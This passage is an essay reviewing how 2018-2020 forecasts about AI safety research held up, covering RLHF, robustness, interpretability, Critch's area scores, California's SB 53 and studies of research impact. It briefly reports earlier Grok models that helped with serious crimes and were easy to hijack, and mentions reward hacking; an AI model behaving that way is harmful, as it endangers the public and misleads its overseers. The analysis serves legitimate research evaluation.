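| Approach | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leveraging existing data | Borne out | Pretraining on human writing teaches models a great deal about what people want. |
| Natural language | Borne out | People instruct and correct models in words, although the protected channel never arrived. |
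| Adversarial training | Borne out | Developers search for prompts that break a model and train on what they find. |
| Side-constraints | Borne out | Separate filters block dangerous answers. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. |
| Online feedback | Borne out | New human judgements during training correct errors that a frozen reward model would go on rewarding. |
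| Off-policy feedback | Untested | People have judged imagined behaviour only in simple simulations. |
| Hierarchical feedback | Faded | DeepSeek tried scoring individual steps of reasoning and reported in 2025 that the benefit did not justify the extra computation. |
| Inductive bias | Untested | Nobody has shown that a built-in assumption makes a large reward model safer. |

Five of these eight have held up, but uncertainty estimates and model-based reinforcement learning have not yet done so as defences for large models. The sample is small, but it suggests that someone could have picked useful research in 2018. However, the plan did not rank its approaches, so a student who read it would not have known which to choose.

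### Critch's scores

In November 2020, Andrew Critch gave each of ten research areas scores out of 10 in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He called the scores entirely subjective. The "helpfulness" score measures how much new work in an area would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, allowing for the fact that other people might use the results harmfully. The "neglect" score measures how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, regardless of how fashionable the area is.

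| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability (making it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
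| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness (reliability when conditions change) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

None of the five subfields has its own row, but the two lowest rows cover much of the same research. Critch's robustness examples include Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector for unfamiliar inputs. His preference learning examples include Christiano and colleagues' experiments with human comparisons and ReQueST, the method for learning from imagined behaviour.

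The scores follow from a theory about how technical research affects politics. Critch expected society to make more and more "governance demands" on AI companies, for example that their systems be fair or not cause human extinction. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away. This is harder if the technique is one year away, and harder still if researchers have already published it. Critch therefore thought computer scientists could help most by anticipating demands and showing honestly that companies could meet them.

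Interpretability scores well on this theory because it would help outsiders hold developers responsible and help rival countries check each other's systems before signing a treaty. Preference learning and robustness score badly because companies need both to sell products. Companies would pay for this research anyway, and more of it would mainly bring powerful systems to market sooner.

### The forecasts so far

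The forecasts of neglect are for 2030, but some already look accurate. In one of the best predictions from the period, Critch worried that preference learning would "take off" in the 2020s and suggested that companies would mostly use it to make products people wanted. ChatGPT, a product trained with RLHF, appeared two years later.

The forecast that robustness would hardly be neglected by 2030 looks less likely to hold. Critch reasoned that commercial pressure would produce the necessary progress, but strong incentives evidently do not guarantee a solution. A later post that Hendrycks co-wrote points out that Tesla had used petabytes of driving data to pursue robustness without solving the problem, and that no model matched people's resistance to deliberately misleading images, even on handwritten digits.

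Critch correctly predicted that interest in interpretability would grow. Several leading developers now have interpretability teams, and techniques such as activation patching are common. But the research that grew differs somewhat from what the post recommended. Cynthia Rudin, who argues for building models that people can understand from the start, co-wrote four of Critch's seven examples, and no leading language model is built that way. Only one example, by Chris Olah and colleagues, clearly belongs to the tradition of studying the insides of trained networks. Critch also expected interpretability to become a crucial bottleneck for many companies' products, but developers have made major progress with models they barely understand. The score of 8 for helpfulness is still untested, because nobody has shown that understanding a network's insides prevented a serious failure.

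### A test from California

Laws are one way to test the theory about governance demands. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It also covers dangers from models that a company uses only internally.

This fits Critch's argument for giving accountability an 8. He complained that a technology company could build almost anything in a private laboratory, while a drug company needs permission to make viruses, has to follow standard safety procedures and must accept outside audits. SB 53 addresses part of this complaint by requiring developers to follow safety procedures, but they write these themselves, and the law requires neither a licence nor an outside audit.

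It is less clear that technical research made the law possible. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, objected in the comments on Critch's post that regulators already required such companies to document every step of development and could keep their products off the market. Regulators could apply the same rules to AI without a new algorithm. The parts of SB 53 on incidents and whistleblowers support his objection, since they depend on paperwork and legal protection.

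The part on frameworks supports Critch better. A framework is of little use unless a developer can test for dangerous abilities, and that did take research. Anthropic and OpenAI showed that frameworks were feasible by publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and California made them compulsory two years later, much as Critch had described. But evaluations of dangerous abilities were not among the ten areas, and SB 53 does not require any technique from interpretability, fairness or computational social choice. So far, Critch's theory has done better than the scores derived from it, but Critch was thinking about demands over the next 10 to 30 years, so it is still early.

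Daniel Filan also objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or useless. For example, established companies sometimes influence regulators to go easy on them and hard on newcomers. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but thought it valuable for governments to start regulating even if the first rules were imperfect. The criticism about favoring established companies mostly doesn't apply to SB 53, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers.

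### The case against the low scores

Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 experiments with human preferences, challenged the score for robustness in the same discussion. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better research changes when they release it but not how reliable it is. Christiano thought companies weighed reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100, and would have settled for 50 of each. If new research adds 10 points of reliability, the company might release a system with 60 for reliability and 40 for speed, which would give users a safer product.

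Critch replied that real release decisions depend mainly on reliability. The evidence since then favours Christiano. xAI writes that earlier generations of Grok would help with serious crimes and were easy to hijack, yet the company had released them. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company with a fixed but very low standard would have done the same. But it does show that market pressure alone did not make released systems reliable.

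Rohin Shah used the theory of governance demands to argue against the scores for preference learning and robustness, which were the two lowest. Most demands, Shah argued, will be for AI systems to have some property that people can describe only loosely, such as fairness. Developers would then need to work out which behaviour has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure that it continues to do so in new situations. The second step requires something close to preference learning, and the third requires robustness. Developers now do roughly this when they turn a written policy into training data and then attack the resulting model to see whether it still follows the policy. Another commenter, Nisan, added that better alignment techniques would make it easier to demand that companies not release products that do things nobody wants.

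These objections are strong because they hold even if Critch's premises are true. They suggest that 1 out of 10 was too low for both areas, even for someone who cares mainly about future regulation.

### Did RLHF raise or lower the risk?

Critch's lowest scores also depend on a disagreement that the record cannot settle. RLHF made language models more helpful and easier to control, but it also made them popular, which drew money and competitors into the field. Critch had warned in 2020 that progress in alignment would shorten the time available for AI treaties. Hendrycks and a co-author make a related complaint about training models on people's preferences between answers. They argue that because "humans prefer smarter models", such work tends to increase capability along with safety. They would rather teach models lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality.

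Christiano's more direct case for alignment research is that highly capable systems are less likely to pursue something nobody wants if developers can better control what those systems try to do. Defenders of RLHF also argue that companies would soon have found another way to turn language models into products, so holding RLHF back would have gained little time.

Whether the research reduced risk overall depends heavily on the estimates used. Shah put the chance of a catastrophic failure of alignment at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. Research that removed a tenth of that danger would lower the total risk by one percentage point. The same research would be harmful overall if earlier deployment added two points of risk from war or bad government, but beneficial if it added only half a point. Nobody can measure these quantities, because that would require observing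 a world in which RLHF arrived five years later.

Even with perfect estimates, Critch's scores would depend on values. They cover only outcomes about as bad as extinction, so RLHF gets no credit for making an assistant less likely to mislead or insult its users. Critch also wanted to bring the risk of extinction below 3%, or even 1%, which makes lost time for governance look very harmful. Someone who gave more weight to present users, or who would accept more risk for faster progress in medicine, could agree with Critch on every fact and still score preference learning highly.

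## Why the relevance of research is hard to forecast

Researchers may have expected too much of the five subfields for several reasons, each with a different remedy. Those who pictured the wrong kind of AI needed a better forecast of AI, but those who overlooked the resources a method requires only needed to work out how those requirements grow.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
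| --- | --- |
| Researchers pictured the wrong kind of AI | The methods help agents like those of 2018, but not language models of any size |
| The methods cost too much on large models | The methods help small language models, and cheaper versions catch on |
| Small experiments misled people | Results change on harder or more realistic tests, even when cost is no obstacle |
| Researchers favoured the fields they had trained in | Specialists rate a method more highly than outsiders who know the same evidence, and are wrong more often |

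### A different kind of AI

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, both then at DeepMind, led a conference session in London on whether safety research on current systems would carry over to very different ones. Krakovna's account, *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, compares this to working on road safety in the age of the horse and carriage. People could have invented seat belts and stop lights, which cars also need. Leike suggested that imagining super-fast horses could even have led them to the idea of keeping pedestrians off highways. But they might also have worried that high speeds would harm the human body, and would not have foreseen air pollution.

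Krakovna and Leike scored a list of assumptions on how much safety work relied on each and how likely each was to hold for general AI. They thought the field relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and they would have been very surprised if general AI did not use it. That expectation has held up so far, because developers train language models with reinforcement learning.

One item on the list concerned optimising separate tasks. Krakovna took this to mean training an agent from scratch for each task, while Leike took it to mean giving an agent any objective, however broad. Krakovna attributed their different scores to the wording. So the assumption that agents would start from scratch, which later failed, came up mainly as a possible misunderstanding.

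This explanation fits model-based reinforcement learning well. ReQueST made simulated agents safer, but language models have no separate world model for it to use. The explanation does not fit active learning or invariant risk minimisation. Active learning did no better than random choice on Atari games in 2018, with the kind of agent people had in mind, and invariant risk minimisation failed on photographs, the kind of data in its main example.

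### Costs that grow with the model

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. For example, neural networks lacked suitable chips for decades.

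Sutton's essay implies that methods that build in causal structure should keep losing ground as computing gets cheaper. Hooker's suggests that Bayesian methods could recover once someone designs chips for them.

A method's relevance also depends on how its compute and memory requirements grow with model size. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much compute and memory as one network, whatever the network's size. A full covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters, so growth in model size alone was enough to rule it out. A developer could still use an ensemble of small language models.

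Ensembles did well on small classifiers, so developers probably do not train ensembles of large models because doing so takes too much computation. This explains much less about the other failures. The near-exact posterior used an enormous amount of computation and still did worse than a single network on badly corrupted images. Invariant risk minimisation only adds a penalty to ordinary training, so it never needed especially heavy computation.

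### Small experiments

Small experiments misled people about invariant risk minimisation, whose success on coloured digits did not carry over to real images. Penalising disagreement between reward models also looked better with a simulated judge than with human annotations.

Small experiments can also make a method look worse than it is. Active learning did not help on CartPole, which was too easy, but it produced large gains on language models years later. Repeating an experiment at several sizes to see whether the ranking of the methods changes is better than simply discounting every result from a toy problem. Wenzel and colleagues saw an early warning of this kind in 2020, when larger networks needed posteriors further from the one that Bayesian theory prescribes.

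Medicine has a similar problem with animal experiments. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 treatments for acute stroke that researchers had tested on animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced the damage in animals about as much as the others had. The strength of the animal results evidently did not determine which treatments moved forward.

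### Loyalty to a field

People who have spent years on a method have reason to hope that it matters, but they also know it best, so their enthusiasm alone doesn't show that they are biased. To tell whether it comes from bias or knowledge, someone would have to give specialists and outsiders the same evidence, ask both for probabilities, and check years later whose were more accurate.

Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers favor their own subfields when predicting what will help AI safety, and the available evidence points both ways. Most of the 25 researchers who called for more Bayesian deep learning in 2024 worked on it. But Hobbhahn and Farquhar moved away from posteriors despite training in Bayesian methods, and people outside the field, including Steinhardt and Open Philanthropy staff, also liked uncertainty research.

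Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested a related bias at a leading medical research university. They randomly assigned 150 grant proposals to 142 faculty members for evaluation, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. A one standard deviation increase in a proposal's novelty lowered its expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. This suggests that experts favour familiar kinds of research, but not necessarily their own. In the version of the study published in 2016, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. A preference for established work could have helped the five subfields in 2018, since all were respectable academic topics with a long history.

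### Tracing technologies back to research

Since at least the 1960s, governments have been trying to find out which research proves useful. In Project Hindsight, the US Department of Defense studied 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of equipment. Teams of specialists compared each with an older system that did a similar job, identified the new ideas that had made it better, and traced each idea to its source. They spent about three months on each system and found 710 of these ideas, which they called "events".

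Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

The US National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected science, responded with a study called TRACES. TRACES followed the history of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the electron microscope, as far back as the 1850s. It found that about 70% of the important events were research with no particular application in mind, and that this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

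Much of the disagreement between the two studies arises because Hindsight looked only at work done after the Second World War. Sherwin and Isenson said that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. The studies also chose different kinds of technology and classified research differently. Each also favoured the kind of research its sponsor existed to support.

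In TRACES, 85% of the undirected research behind an innovation had already happened ten years before the innovation appeared, as had 62% of the research aimed at a practical goal. Looking back only ten years would have missed most of both kinds, which suggests that an early assessment can overlook a lot of relevant research. The predictions about AI safety are six to eight years old. AI moves faster than the technologies in TRACES, and ChatGPT came only five years after the 2017 experiments with human preferences. Even so, judging the predictions this soon favours research aimed at the systems of the day.

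*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report on Hindsight from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes at least three cases, including the Lance missile, in which development began after someone had given an assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed. It did not, and about 41% of the events behind the Lance came after development had started. The engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from earlier systems. Since people about to build a missile misjudged what research it still needed, it is not surprising that AI researchers struggled to predict what research would help with systems that nobody had designed yet.

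The Hindsight team also found that some important scientific contributions came from outside the circle of recognised experts. In the sample it examined, the researchers and their peers had known about one another's work but disagreed sharply about the approach that eventually proved useful. In each case the successful researcher left the group and found new funding. The report concludes that every field should have several independent sources of money.

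### The same question in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps did not think that lessons from weapons development should guide medical research. In 1976 they published a study of the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine. With the help of experts, they identified the key articles behind each advance and judged what kind of research each article reported. They classified 62% of the key articles as basic research and found that 41% of all the key articles had no clinical purpose at the time.

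Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the original method, as described, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They instead surveyed experts to choose five advances and used publication databases to find the research behind them. By this method, between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, and it was about 17 years old when it contributed to an advance. Grant and colleagues warned against making too much of these figures, because their own method had serious limitations.

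A range from 2% to 62% suggests that the answer depends heavily on who does the classifying and how. How much Bayesian deep learning contributed also depends on classification. If ensembles count as Bayesian, as Wilson argued, the field produced one of the best ways to keep small classifiers calibrated, but otherwise it produced much less.

### Starting from the promises

All these studies began with successes and worked backwards, so they could not show how often promising research fails. Ioannidis describes a study that instead followed 101 articles, published from 1979 to 1983 in leading basic science journals, that clearly promised a major new treatment or form of prevention. The table shows what had happened about 20 years later.

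| Stage | Technologies, out of 101 |
| --- | --- |
| Tested in a published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one positive trial | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In wide clinical use | 1 |

A fifth possible explanation for the record in AI safety is that most promising research fails, whatever the researchers believe about the future. If each of the five subfields had a 5% chance of success, about the rate at which the medical promises led to a licensed treatment, there would be a 77% chance that none succeeded, even if nobody had made any special mistake.

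The rest of the 2018 chart doesn't fit this explanation, since five of the other eight approaches have held up. If each of the eight had also had a 5% chance, the odds of five or more succeeding would have been about 1 in 65,000. Part of the difference must come from a lower standard of success, since a new training method doesn't need a licence or years of clinical trials. But Leike and colleagues also seem to have chosen well. It probably helped that several of their approaches were broad, since "natural language" could succeed in more ways than a particular approximation to the posterior.

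The medical study also found that articles with authors from industry were ten times as likely to lead to experiments on people. Companies may have backed the most promising ideas, but it is also plausible that research is more likely to reach users when the people doing it work near those who would have to adopt it. RLHF and Constitutional AI came largely from companies building large models.

### Can reviewers pick the best proposals?

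One large test of expert forecasts comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose reviewers give each grant application a percentile score, where lower is better. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 found that these scores predicted results. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

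Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 NIH grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, leaving out the rest because few applications with worse scores now get funding. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant with many citations had a better score than one with few 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

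The two results are compatible. In the larger analysis, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations. That is a real average difference, but it is so small compared with the differences between individual grants that it would account for less than 1% of the variation.

Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound grant applications from seriously flawed ones, but doubt that reviewers can rank the sound ones. They suggest choosing among the best 20% by lottery or according to the agency's priorities. If AI safety is similar, experts in 2018 could reasonably have listed ten plausible approaches, but nobody should have expected them to rank the ten correctly.

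The comparison is limited because both analyses covered only funded applications, and because citations measure attention rather than usefulness. Researchers often cited Bayesian deep learning, for example, but developers ignored it.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986) reached a similar conclusion about whole research programmes. The US Congress had asked whether it could treat spending on science like a financial investment. Economists could estimate the average return on past research, but they had no reliable formula for future returns. One reason was that innovations often depended on decades-old work in seemingly unrelated fields. Activation patching is a small example, since it borrows from statistical methods developed to study causes outside computing.

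### What a look back can miss

Anyone judging the predictions in 2026 knows how AI turned out, which makes some mistakes look more obvious than they were. A fair assessment has to rest on the evidence available then. By that standard, the enthusiasm for active learning deserves more criticism than the neglect of language models, because Ibarz and colleagues had already tried active learning and dropped it.

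Five subfields are also a small sample, and they are not independent. Bayesian deep learning, uncertainty estimation and active learning all rely on similar estimates of a model's uncertainty, so the five outcomes provide less information than independent ones would.

The predictions people still discuss are not a random sample either. Hobbhahn's change of mind is well known because he wrote about it on a public forum. Others may have predicted in 2018, without leaving a record, that language models would make human feedback cheap or that some now-forgotten technique would solve reward hacking.

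Research also has effects through the people it trains, which are hard to see by looking at methods. Hindsight found that undirected science often reached weapons engineers through their university education. Similarly, Hobbhahn's training in Bayesian methods may have helped Apollo Research even if the organization never uses those methods. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Machine Learning PhDs* calls a doctorate in machine learning potentially excellent preparation for safety research, mainly because of the skills involved, and does not tell readers to pick a particular subfield. This is sensible advice when a doctorate takes four to six years. Someone who chose a topic in 2018 would have finished between 2022 and 2024, when the leading systems were quite different.

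Finally, a field can become useful late, as active learning still might. Saying that a method has faded therefore describes its record so far and does not predict whether it will be useful later.

### What grew and what shrank

Publication counts can partly correct for selective memory because they include work that nobody talks about any more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used them in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. It grouped papers into clusters by citation links, then looked for clusters related to robustness, interpretability and reward learning. The clusters show how each area has grown, which countries are active in it and which papers are most influential.

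The choice of categories limits what such a map can show about forecasts. CSET derived its three areas from a 2018 article by DeepMind researchers and from the topics of Open Philanthropy's fellowship. The map can show whether the areas people named in 2018 grew, but it will tend to miss areas they didn't name, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The robustness category covers deliberate attacks and accidental failures on unfamiliar data, so rapid growth in work on attacks could hide a decline in Bayesian approaches to unfamiliar data.

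A count of papers should also be compared with the size of the wider field. Suppose the number of papers on Bayesian networks doubled from 500 a year to 1,000, while the number on machine learning as a whole rose from 20,000 to 80,000. The share on Bayesian networks would have halved, from 2.5% to 1.25%. Ioannidis found this pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Three approaches attracted attention one after another between the 1980s and the late 1990s. After each peak, the approach's share of biology papers declined, even though the number of papers on it stayed high.

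Old fields can persist long after most people have moved on, with their own meetings and journals. Papers on Bayesian neural networks still appear in 2026, but that alone is weak evidence that the methods are useful. A field's shrinking share of research is not good evidence that it failed, either. Ioannidis compares some new fields to "searching under yet another new lamppost", meaning that researchers move because a new technology has made something easy to study. Many safety researchers switched to language models once they could get access to them, and they probably would have done so whether or not their earlier topics had any value.

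### Forecasts that someone could score

Most predictions from 2018 to 2020 were too vague to score. Even Critch's numbers for neglect have no agreed measure, so two fair judges could disagree in 2030 about whether interpretability deserved a 2. A checkable forecast names a technique, a safety failure, a simpler alternative to beat, a date and a probability. It also says who will decide the outcome. For example:

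- By the end of 2029, at least two of the five largest AI developers will report that they penalise disagreement between reward models when training a released model. Probability: 10%.
- By the same date, a published experiment on a released model will show that this penalty cuts reward hacking by at least a fifth compared with simple averaging. Probability: 15%.

Separating adoption from effectiveness matters because developers could adopt a method that doesn't work or ignore one that does. The Brier score, where lower is better, can then reward accuracy. If developers don't adopt the penalty, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 50% scores 0.25. If they do adopt it, the first forecaster scores 0.81 and the second still scores 0.25.

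Two lists from 2025 could serve as a starting point. *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, reports how 53 specialists rated 105 research areas for importance and tractability. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use.

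The survey is easier to score because it ranks its areas. If developers rely on ten of the 105 areas in 2030, each of those ten can be paired with each of the other 95, which gives 950 pairs. The score is the share of pairs in which the specialists ranked the useful area higher. But 95% of random rankings would score between about 0.31 and 0.69. If the specialists did only as well as the NIH reviewers, who scored 0.54, we could not distinguish their ranking from a random one.

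The *Singapore Consensus* groups topics without scoring them, so it can fail mainly by omitting a topic. In a fair test, independent judges would list the methods that developers rely on in 2030, without looking at the *Consensus*, and then count how many it had named specifically enough to guide a research project.

Forecasts also affect what they predict. If funders follow the survey, its top areas will get more money and produce more results, while the bottom areas may fail because nobody tried them. A lottery would also help with this problem. Funders could reject weak proposals, choose among the rest at random, and record in advance which ones their experts would have picked. Comparing the experts' favourites with the other winners would show how good the experts' judgement was. New Zealand's Health Research Council already chooses some of its grants by lottery, according to Fang and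 colleagues, so the idea is practical.
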